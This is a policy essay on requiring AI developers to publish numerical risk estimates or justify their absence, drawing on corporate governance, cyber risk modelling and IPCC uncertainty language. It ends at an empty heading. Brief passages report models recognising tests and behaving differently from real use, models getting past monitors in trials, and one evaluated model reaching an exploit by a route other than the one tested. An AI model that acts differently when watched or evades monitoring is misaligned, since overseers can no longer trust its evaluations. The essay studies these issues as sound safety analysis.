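# Comply-or-explain requirements for hard-to-quantify risks in frontier AI safety frameworks

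## What would the rule require, and of whom?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish frontier AI safety frameworks, which set out how they identify, assess and limit severe risks from those models. The testing that follows produces many numbers, but seldom one for how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is an example.

Two days before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it was the company's first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. Part of the evidence was its score of 100% on a hacking test called ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System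 Card* (2026) explains that the test gives a model five attempts to turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into a working attack. A model earns full marks for a flaw if it manages to run code of its own choosing. Otherwise, it earns the share it achieved of the 16 signs of progress that graders check for. The final score is the average over all 41 flaws.

OpenAI had to qualify even this score in writing, warning that it may be inflated because Astra may have seen these old flaws in training. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was being tested on, but recalled a different one from memory and used that to get in.

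In the same system card, OpenAI names three catastrophes that its safeguards should prevent: a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into international financial systems with losses in the billions of dollars. It gives no probability for any of them and no reason for the omission. It instead judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The card summarises a longer internal report on the safeguards, which may contain an estimate that outsiders have not seen.

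OpenAI complied with its own framework here by supplying the required finding about capability and judgement about safeguards. But a test score is not a probability of disaster, which also depends on who tries to misuse the model, how often the safeguards fail, and what defenders do in the meantime.

### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The survey's 2024 edition lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the three companies with detailed policies at that stage.

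The practice spread because governments asked for it. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Each signatory promised to publish a framework stating the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if nothing could keep its risks below that point.

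A footnote to the commitments, reprinted in the forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, lets signatories define thresholds by what a model can do, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place, or by other factors. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes the two main options. A capability threshold identifies an ability that could create unacceptable risk if nobody mitigated it, while a risk threshold states the unacceptable level in numbers, for instance as a likelihood. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR found in December 2025 contain capability thresholds. OpenAI's Critical level is one of these, so a hacking benchmark and a set of expert trials could settle whether Astra had reached it.

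Frontier safety frameworks may do little to bind the developers that write them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' frameworks and found commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would still score only 54%, three times the current median. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most such risk management is also still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

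### Three ways to state one risk

A risk has two components: the probability of a harm and its severity. Bengio and colleagues use the same pair when they write of institutions acting in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of risks. Where a risk has several possible outcomes, analysts often combine the two into an expected harm, the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity:

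expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

A developer can state probability and severity in figures, in words, or in something between the two. The table shows the third of OpenAI's scenarios, the intrusion into financial systems, stated each way. All the figures and ratings are invented for illustration.

| Form | The same risk in that form |
|---|---|
| Quantitative | In the year after release, there is about a 0.5% chance (range 0.2% to 1%) that someone uses the model to carry out such an intrusion. If it happens, the average loss is $4 billion. |
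| Semi-quantitative | Likelihood 2 out of 5, where 2 means 0.1% to 1% a year. Severity 4 out of 5, where 4 means a loss of $1 billion to $10 billion. |
| Qualitative | Unlikely, but very damaging. The model makes it much quicker to find flaws in banking software. Attackers would still need to know how payment systems work, and monitoring should catch a long campaign. The weakest evidence concerns attackers who take over a trusted customer's account. |

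The quantitative version lets a regulator calculate an expected loss and compare it with the cost of another safeguard. A 0.5% annual chance of losing $4 billion, for example, is an expected loss of $20 million a year. The probability and the size of the loss should still be shown separately, because a 20% chance of losing $100 million has the same expected loss, but a finance ministry would treat the two risks differently. The semi-quantitative version is coarser, and its usefulness depends on the bands. Without them, "2" and "4" are only labels, and their product of 8 has no unit or meaning.

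The qualitative version gives no basis for a sum, but it contains the only explanation of how the harm would come about and where the assessor is least sure. Someone who reads only the quantitative row cannot tell what would make the estimate go up.

A qualitative assessment is the reasoning behind a rating: how the harm could occur, how likely and how severe it is, and what the evidence is. A rating in words only summarizes that assessment. For example, in the system card for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from alignment risks (roughly, from models acting against their developers' intentions) as "low rather than very low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Readers can tell from the rating that the risk went up, but not whether it doubled or grew tenfold. Anthropic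 refers them to a separate risk report, its published assessment of the risks from its current models, for more of this reasoning.

### Comply or explain

The idea of letting an organisation depart from a standard if it publishes its reasons comes from British company regulation. In 1990 and 1991 a run of scandals shook confidence in company accounts. The wallpaper group Coloroll and the conglomerate Polly Peck collapsed suddenly after publishing healthy-looking accounts, as Cambridge Judge Business School's *Access the report* recounts. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International followed, and then Robert Maxwell was found to have taken £440 million from his companies' pension funds. The Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession had meanwhile set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury, and many people expected it to ask for legislation.

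The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) sets out a voluntary Code of Best Practice, but says each listed company should state in its annual report whether it follows the Code and "give reasons for any areas of non-compliance". The Stock Exchange made that statement a condition of listing. For example, a company whose chief executive also chaired the board, against the Code's advice, could keep that arrangement if it disclosed it and explained why. The accountancy body ICAEW describes the Code in its *Cadbury Report* as "widely seen as the first comply-or-explain governance code".

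The Cadbury Committee preferred a voluntary code to a statute for two reasons. A code could allow for differences between companies. A statute would also set a minimum standard, and boards would be more likely to follow its letter than its spirit. The Committee expected shareholders to put pressure on companies, backed by the threat of legislation if companies ignored the Code.

The Stock Exchange could censure a company that broke the listing obligation. Auditors were to review the compliance statement before publication, but only the parts they could verify objectively. Shareholders were to judge whether a company's reasons for not complying were good, and could vote against the board or sell their shares. The comply-or-explain principle has lasted and is now central to UK corporate governance, though this doesn't show that companies' explanations have been good.

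### The rule and its rivals

Carried over to frontier AI, the method suggests a rule with two parts:

1. For every severe risk that it identifies, the developer publishes a qualitative assessment, with no exceptions.
2. For each of those risks, the developer also publishes a numerical estimate of probability and severity, or justifies in writing why it gives none.

"Comply" therefore means quantify the risk, and "explain" means justify the missing number. A range or a probability distribution would be as acceptable as a single figure. Developers have this choice only in the second part of the rule, so one that produces a probability must still give the account in words. This makes the rule stricter than its British model, since the Cadbury Committee did not expect boards to comment on each item of the Code that they followed.

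Under this rule, OpenAI's perfect score on ExploitBench and Astra's refusal of 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in one set of OpenAI's tests would count as evidence in the qualitative assessment, but neither is an estimate of the risk. The financial scenario includes a rough severity (losses in the billions) but no probability, so OpenAI would have to provide one or explain why it is missing.

In an adequate explanation (this example is also invented), a company might say that it can measure how well the model writes exploits but has no data on how many groups would attempt an attack on payment systems. It might add that the experts it consulted gave estimates between 0.01% and 10%, and that it will try again to quantify the risk once it has six months of misuse reports. Saying only that the science of AI risk is too immature for reliable numbers would be boilerplate, because any company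 could say it about any risk.

Some companies already offer a general reason of this kind. Microsoft, in a framework extract that METR reproduces, defends qualitative capability thresholds on the grounds that they give flexibility while the understanding of frontier risk is still "nascent and evolving". That is a fair reason for the design of a whole framework, but the proposed rule would require companies to give a separate reason for each risk, just as the Cadbury Committee wanted boards to address each area of non-compliance individually.

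The rule would apply to developers that publish frontier AI safety frameworks. In December 2025 these were the twelve companies on METR's list, which ranged from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to much smaller firms such as Magic. A legal version could apply to the developers that California's Senate Bill 53 already requires to publish a framework. Each company would meet the requirement in the documents it publishes about particular models, such as system cards or risk reports.

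The amount of work would vary a lot between developers, because the rule covers only risks that the developer has identified. At the time of METR's survey, Google DeepMind's framework covered five kinds of threat, including harmful manipulation and misalignment, while Meta's covered two. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the industry has no broad consensus on which risks belong in a framework beyond weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. A developer that identified fewer risks would have less to explain, so the rule would create an unwelcome incentive to leave risks out.

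Three other rules could take its place:

- **Mandatory numbers:** the developer estimates the probability and severity of every identified risk, however weak the data.
- **Free choice of format:** the developer uses words or figures as it sees fit and owes nobody a reason.
- **Capability thresholds alone:** the developer tests for specified abilities and adds safeguards when a model reaches them, without saying how likely any harm is.

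### Rigour, gaming and accountability

The analogy with company boards is imperfect, and the difference affects the whole case for the rule. The Cadbury Committee said that its Code closely reflected existing best practice. Companies knew how to appoint an audit committee, and non-compliance was the exception that needed a reason. But nobody has a settled method for estimating the chance that an AI model helps to bring down a payment system. Developers might therefore usually give explanations and only rarely numbers, in which case the rule's value would depend almost entirely on how good the explanations are. Three tests help to judge their quality.

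The duty adds rigour if it improves the analysis itself. Having to justify a missing probability might push a safety team to consult experts, or to notice that it has no data on attempted misuse. Or the team might do the same work it would have done anyway and leave the explanation to the legal department. Longer documents would not show which had happened, but a changed estimate, a new experiment or a delayed release would be evidence that the analysis had improved.

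The rule can be gamed if a company can satisfy it in form only. The obvious way to do this is with boilerplate. A company could also hastily make up a number, such as 1%, because that is easier than writing an honest page about why no estimate exists.

Accountability requires someone who can recognise a bad explanation and act on it. The Cadbury Committee expected shareholders to do this. But most people whom a cyberattack on critical infrastructure would hurt own no shares in the developer, and several developers have no publicly traded shares to sell. A rule could therefore produce rigorous explanations and still fail to create accountability if their readers had no power to reject them.

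Evidence on all three comes from the long record of corporate governance codes, the safety cases and risk reports that AI companies have published, and US environmental impact statements. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Federal agencies must prepare environmental impact statements before any action that would significantly affect the environment, and they too have had to justify gaps in what they know.

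## Why are some AI risks hard to put a number on?

Whether a developer has a good reason for leaving out a number depends on why it could not produce one. It might lack data that somebody could collect by next year. Or the risk might depend on decisions attackers have not yet made, in which case no amount of data will settle it. Looking at serious attempts to quantify AI risks helps to tell these cases apart.

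SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, led one of the first systematic attempts to quantify AI risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), divides the work into scenario building, which traces the path from a hazard to a harm, and risk quantification, which attaches numbers to that path.

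### From a scenario to a distribution

A scenario specifies an attacker, a target and a method. The study's nine scenarios range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state that steals defence secrets. Murray and colleagues document one in full, in which a criminal group of about ten people, with about $1 million in resources, breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in its public-facing software. The group steals data, encrypts the company's systems and demands a ransom, hoping for about $100,000 on average.

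Four factors determine the expected harm from such attacks in a year:

annual harm = number of groups × attempts per group × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split the attack into steps. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics that hackers use, and kept the eleven that this attack can't do without, such as getting in, moving from one machine to the next and encrypting files. If any step fails, the whole attack fails. The overall chance is therefore a product, in which each step's probability assumes that the previous step worked:

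P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step 11, given step 10)

Small changes in each step's chance of success compound over a chain this long. If each of the eleven steps had an 80% chance of working (an invented figure), the attack would succeed 9% of the time. At 90% per step, it would succeed 31% of the time. An AI that helped a little at every step could more than triple the number of successful attacks.

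The next step is to estimate a baseline, the level of risk when attackers get no useful help from AI. The estimate for the number of groups shows how much guesswork this takes. Murray and colleagues began with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by larger gangs. They assumed that around 200 of these were ten-person groups and that 40% of those targeted companies of the right size, leaving 80. They then assumed that 40% of the 80 both stole and encrypted data, leaving 32, and that 29% of the 32 got in through software flaws, leaving about 10. Their sources disagreed about how many groups both steal and encrypt data, so they took the figure easiest to use. The final range was 1 to 40 groups, with 10 as the most likely value.

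They estimated attempts per group in three ways: a ceiling of 150 a year based on staff time, 350 based on the record of successful attacks, and 400 based on the number of attacks a group would need to earn about one ransom a month. They chose 200 as the most likely value, with a range of 75 to 500. Before accounting for AI, the number of groups multiplied by the attempts per group comes to 2,000 attempts a year using the most likely values, 75 using the two low ends, and 20,000 using the two high ends.

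No data link an AI's test scores to the amount of crime it enables, so the researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts for estimates, and nine took part. Each expert imagined an AI that could solve hacking tasks up to a certain difficulty, drawn from the benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench, and estimated the new value of each factor. An estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. This one scenario required 50 such estimates from each expert. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them, a procedure known as a Delphi study. Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too long, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five specialists for those.

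In the last step, the researchers combined the estimates by fitting a probability distribution to each one and running a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for every factor and multiplies the values. The results form a distribution of possible annual losses. Multiplying everyone's best guesses would be misleading, because a best guess leaves out the small chance of a very high value.

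The best AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, AI seemed to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues offer two reasons. The simulated specialists thought that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled hackers. They also gave much narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the rare high values that pull an average up, so part of the apparent drop in risk came from overconfidence.

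The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Their models also rest on the assumption that attackers can get past an AI's safeguards, and leave out any new defences, so the results are not estimates of how much risk a particular release would add.

### How uncertainty multiplies

A simplified version of the ransomware model, with partly invented figures, has 10 groups that each make 200 attempts a year, with a 10% success rate and a loss of $100,000 per success. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If each of the four factors could be three times too high or three times too low, the estimate could be up to 81 times too high or too low, because the errors multiply when they all push it in the same direction.

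If the errors are independent, some of them will cancel out. On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, and independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(4 × (log 3)²) = 2 × log 3 = log 9

The product is then uncertain by a factor of 9 in either direction. But if all four factors are wrong in the same direction, the errors don't cancel. They add up to 4 × log 3, or log 81, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 81. The table also includes a case in between.

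| How the four errors are related | Uncertainty either way | Range around $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Factor of 9 | $2.2 million to $180 million |
| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | Factor of about 32 | $0.6 million to $650 million |
| All in the same direction | Factor of 81 | $0.25 million to $1.6 billion |

Choosing the right row takes judgement. Most current risk models assume that their factors are independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, calls this assumption "rarely justified". Errors in AI risk estimates can easily be correlated, because an expert who underrates an AI model's hacking ability will probably also underrate how many people could use it to attack, how often they would try and how often they would succeed. Checking every pair of factors soon becomes impractical,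 since a risk model with ten factors has 45 pairs.

Murray and colleagues partly address this problem by taking all the values in each simulated draw from the same expert, so that someone who is pessimistic about one factor stays pessimistic about the rest. This method can't correct a mistake that all nine experts share.

A very wide range can still be useful. For example, if a regulator would tolerate expected losses of up to $5 billion a year, even the widest range in the table would fall below that limit. The proposed rule accepts ranges, so high uncertainty is a weak reason for giving no number. A better reason would be that the developer can't defend either end of the range.

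### A measured capability and an unmeasured risk

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range (a simulated company network built for testing). Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the range that a model first completed in April, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

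GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, which took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Evaluators can even quantify the uncertainty in the success rate. Assuming independent runs, if GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this range were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of winning twelve times in a row, so 78% is a reasonable lower bound.

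No similar calculation gives the chance that somebody uses the model to cripple a real company. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An analyst would need to account for attackers, safeguards and defenders, which any test score leaves out, and would also need to know how many real networks resemble Zero Energy and how much damage an intrusion would do.

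The test is evidence about one factor in the ransomware model, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The cost of $168 also suggests that money wouldn't limit the number of attempts. A hundred more successful runs would raise the lower bound on the chance of success from 78% to 97%, but would provide no information about the attackers.

### How good are the forecasters?

Experts would have to supply most of the missing factors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). But there is little evidence that experts can estimate AI risks well. The SaferAI study compares its estimators only with one another, because there are no outcomes yet to score them against.

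An expert who disagrees with everyone else should normally be less sure and give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert's ranges followed this pattern, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, which isn't very reassuring. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a value three times lower. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the chance that a step succeeds. That may be partly because a probability can't go above 1, while a quantity has no such limit.

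The simulated specialists' probabilities differed from the human experts' by less than 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the AI's. Nobody knows which was closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues also cite work from 2024 that found language models to be reasonable but not fully accurate forecasters, though those models are now well out of date.

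Zero Energy offers a small check on human judgement. The institute spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote after the test, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." This is a single case, and it concerns a capability rather than a harm, but the people who misjudged it knew the subject as well as anyone.

A longer record of forecasts would be of limited help because severe events are rare. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters and none of them happens. The chance of this result was 37% if the 1% estimate was right and 90% if the true figure was 0.1%. The record is therefore only weak evidence that the estimate was too high, even though the two figures differ by a factor of ten. Forecasters can demonstrate skill much sooner on common events, such as elections or product launches, but that skill may not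 carry over to catastrophes.

### Why the number may be missing

Some risks are hard to quantify because there are no past events to count. Loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside human control, is a clear example. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* calls such scenarios unprecedented by definition. When an event has never happened, statistics can provide only an upper limit on its rate. After t years without one, the 95% upper limit on the annual rate is about 3/t. Four years without a catastrophe would be compatible with a rate as high as 0.75 a year, which is too high to be reassuring. Lowering the limit to 1% a year would take 300 years without a catastrophe, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

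The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a nuclear reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them. According to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, the early estimates were poor, but publishing them let outsiders criticise and improve them. The method works when engineers can list the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended settings. Researchers can still estimate the probability of individual steps in a known path to harm, for instance by measuring how often a model gets past a monitoring system in trials, but they can't estimate the probability of a path that nobody has thought of.

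Attacks on banks or power grids pose a different problem because the attackers adapt. Unlike a valve's failure rate, the risk of an attack can change when someone publishes an assessment of it, since a criminal who reads that banks are weak at detecting stolen accounts may start stealing accounts. Criminals also respond to the police. After law enforcement disrupted the ransomware gang LockBit in February 2024, its affiliates' average payout fell from about $30,000 that year to about $5,000 in 2025, according to figures that Murray and colleagues collected. Many risk modellers use network diagrams whose standard form doesn't allow loops, so it can't directly represent this back-and-forth.

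Better data would remove part of the difficulty. Attackers publicise only their successes and victims often keep quiet, so mandatory incident reports would help. But some of this evidence may soon be impossible to collect. Jackson and colleagues warn that as criminals build AI into their ordinary work, it will become harder to find out how they would have done without it. Researchers also cannot find out what attackers have not yet decided. At most, a developer could offer a short-term estimate with stated conditions, such as the risk over the next six months if defenders patch known flaws at the current rate.

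Alignment risks are hard to quantify because tests may not show how a model normally behaves. If a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 tests, a tester would usually conclude that it does so less than about once in 1,000 uses. That conclusion holds only if the tests are a fair sample of real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. If a model recognises a test, the result describes only its behaviour in tests, and running 3,000 more of the same kind won't help. Research has a good chance of reducing this problem, because the behaviour can be observed. Researchers could build more realistic tests, study what happens inside the model, or monitor a sample of its real work. But the problem could return with each new model if more capable models are better at recognising tests.

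Slow and diffuse harms may not involve any event to count. If AI gradually shifts public opinion or makes people worse at deciding things for themselves, there is no date of harm or list of victims to record. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI-generated content can influence people as much as human writing does in experiments, but a laboratory effect on one reader doesn't show how large the effect on a country would be. They also find that even for scams and blackmail, where individual cases are well documented, systematic data on how common and severe the harm is remain limited. Researchers could fill many of these gaps with long studies that compare people who use AI with similar people who don't. But measuring a ten-year effect takes ten years. The developer will have replaced the model long before then, and the result will come too late to inform the decision about whether to release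 it.

Sometimes people have the data but disagree about what to count. Several developers use their frameworks to assess whether a model would give "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues object that the phrase points to a real concern but is too imprecise to enforce consistently. If novices in a trial completed 30% of the laboratory steps with AI and 20% without it, two reviewers could accept both figures and still disagree about whether the difference is meaningful. A larger trial wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

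The same goes for severity. Murray and colleagues measured all harm in dollars for simplicity, although they acknowledge that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill people. Converting deaths into dollars requires a value judgment. An authority can settle such questions by decree, as California did when it defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Otherwise, a developer can choose two or three reasonable definitions and give an estimate for each, so a dispute over definitions rarely justifies giving no number.

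These differences affect what an explanation should contain and how long it should remain valid. A developer that blames missing data should say who could collect them and whether it already holds some, since its own records of attempted misuse are evidence that outsiders can't get. The unpredictability of attackers may remain a valid reason indefinitely, but it affects only part of the calculation, so a developer that cites it could still publish how often its model succeeds in realistic tests and how often its safeguards fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that even an incomplete risk model of this kind has some value, because building one exposes assumptions and gaps in the evidence.

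## How much can a qualitative risk assessment tell its reader?

Under the proposed rule, a developer that can't put a number on a risk would still have to describe it in words. The description is useful only if readers understand it roughly as the writer meant it. Psychologists have tested whether readers do this with reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC assigns a fixed probability range to each of a set of words such as "likely".

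### What readers make of "very unlikely"

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability it was meant to convey, along with the lowest and highest values they thought possible. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also open the IPCC's table of definitions. The other two groups saw a numerical range next to each probability term, either the official range or a narrower one.

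| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate, no range in the text | Median estimate, range in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a range in the text, the typical volunteer took both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean a one-in-three chance, which is more than three times the IPCC's upper limit for "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%. Access to the table of definitions helped only slightly. Ranges in the text helped more, but 41% of best estimates still fell outside the official limits, down from 53%.

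Double negatives in the sentences probably don't explain much of the result. The researchers had rewritten four of the six "unlikely" sentences to balance the set, and three of the new versions contain a double negative, which could have confused people. But estimates didn't differ systematically between sentences that used the same term. The volunteers' age, sex and views on climate change didn't explain much of the result either.

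*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the same pattern in a larger survey, with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. For the most extreme terms, adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. The respondents were members of the public, and a regulator who reads risk reports every week might do better.

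For catastrophic risks, errors at the low end of the probability scale matter most. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 33% will overestimate a risk that the developer puts at 1%, and may also miss a real change in the risk. Almost two-thirds of the volunteers who saw no ranges in the text put at least two of the terms in the wrong order.

Ratings may work better for following one company over time than for comparing two companies. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews finding that each person uses these words fairly consistently but that people differ widely from one another, although other studies dispute that individuals are consistent. Even if they are, comparing a company's ratings over time would be reliable only if the same people kept writing them.

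### How a matrix can rank risks backwards

Many organisations turn such words into priorities with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a rating. In 2008, the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. A grid with two levels on each side is enough to see how (all the figures are invented):

| | Loss under $5 million | Loss of $5 million to $10 million |
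|---|---|---|
| **Probability over 50%** | Medium | High |
| **Probability under 50%** | Low | Medium |

The grid gives these ratings to four hazards:

| Hazard | Probability in a year | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $3.5 million | $1.4 million | Low |
| B | 30% | $4.5 million | $1.35 million | Low |
| C | 15% | $6 million | $0.9 million | Medium |
| D | 65% | $1 million | $0.65 million | Medium |

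A manager who started with the Medium hazards would deal with the two smallest risks first. The matrix ranks all four pairs of a Low and a Medium hazard in the wrong order, while tossing a coin for each pair would rank about two correctly.

A matrix can do worse than chance when probability and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the worse a harm is, the rarer it is. The four hazards follow a simple rule of this kind, which Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, attribute to Cox:

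probability = 0.75 − (loss in millions ÷ 10)

Under this rule, every hazard in a Medium cell has an expected loss below $1.25 million, and every hazard in the Low cell has an expected loss of at least $1.25 million. A matrix could be "very useful" if severe harms were also the more likely ones, as Cox wrote in a passage that the business publisher Wolters Kluwer reprints. But the severity and likelihood of harms from AI are probably negatively correlated, since small frauds are common and attacks on power grids are rare.

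Moving the boundaries between a risk matrix's cells doesn't stop it from rating some equal risks differently. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late that works through the proof, explains this geometrically. On a chart of probability against severity, hazards with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve. The cells have horizontal and vertical edges, so the curve cuts across them, and some hazards on it get different ratings.

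Cox set out three conditions for a risk matrix to be minimally reliable. Every hazard with the top rating should be a larger risk than every hazard with the bottom rating, a small change in likelihood or severity shouldn't move a hazard straight from bottom to top, and equal risks should get equal ratings as far as the grid allows. Only one three-colour pattern for a three-by-three grid meets these conditions, and it gives the lowest rating to everything in the lowest band of likelihood, however severe. That band runs down to zero, so even a terrible outcome in it might have a tiny expected loss. But most AI catastrophes would probably fall in that band, and they would get the same rating as a trivial mishap.

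Real rating schemes can produce the same kind of error. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of applying a military safety standard to two fuel leaks. The standard gives a Medium rating to a leak that spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and a High rating to one that spills 10 pounds once a week.

It is less clear how often risk matrices rank risks the wrong way round in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues built a matrix for 12 infections that patients could catch from blood transfusions in Canada. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), yet the matrix didn't misrank any of the real infections. The researchers found errors only after adding artificial data points that fitted the same trend. However, the matrix gave the same Low rating to real infections whose risks differed by as much as a factor of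 1,000. The researchers advise organisations to let a matrix inform a decision but not drive it.

### What a number leaves out

Numbers can mislead too. Suppose half of a panel of experts put a risk at 0.1% and the other half at 9.9%. The average is 5%, which nobody on the panel believes, and a report that gave only the average would hide the most important finding, that the experts disagree. Budescu notes that most people avoid precise figures because they can imply false precision. Framing also affects how people take a figure, so a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving.

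Words can also carry information that a number leaves out. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that discussions of verbal probabilities assume these phrases mainly indicate a level of probability. But "there is a chance that the safeguards will fail" and "the safeguards are unlikely to fail" could both describe a 10% risk, and the first sounds like a reason to add another safeguard.

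A bare probability also doesn't show how good the evidence is. A developer might estimate a 1% failure rate from 10,000 monitored conversations or from an informal vote. The IPCC addresses this with two scales, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) explain in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. "Likelihood" is a probability, such as 66% to 100% for "likely". "Confidence" describes how well founded a finding is, on five levels from very low to very high. IPCC authors judge confidence from the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and how much the sources agree (low, medium or high). Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that confidence isn't a probability, and that "about as likely as not" should never be used to express a lack of knowledge.

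They also set out six forms a finding can take, depending on how much its authors know. Authors who hardly understand a process describe the evidence and the factors that govern it. With more knowledge, authors can give the direction of a change, then an order of magnitude, a range, a probability and finally a full distribution.

These steps expose a gap in the proposed rule, which treats a risk as either quantified or not. A developer without a defensible range may still know that its new model has made an attack easier, or that a successful attack would cost billions of dollars rather than millions. An explanation that covered only the missing probability would omit this information.

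In practice, the two scales have caused some confusion. *Confident, likely, or both?* examines three IPCC special reports and finds that authors have used confidence terms much more, while critics complain that the line between the scales is unclear. The IPCC had not updated the system since 2010. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* argues that "high confidence" at the end of a general statement can mean little more than "we think that". AI developers could easily pick up the same habit, since a confidence label takes no effort to add and makes an ordinary opinion look like the result of a method.

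### A precedent from food safety

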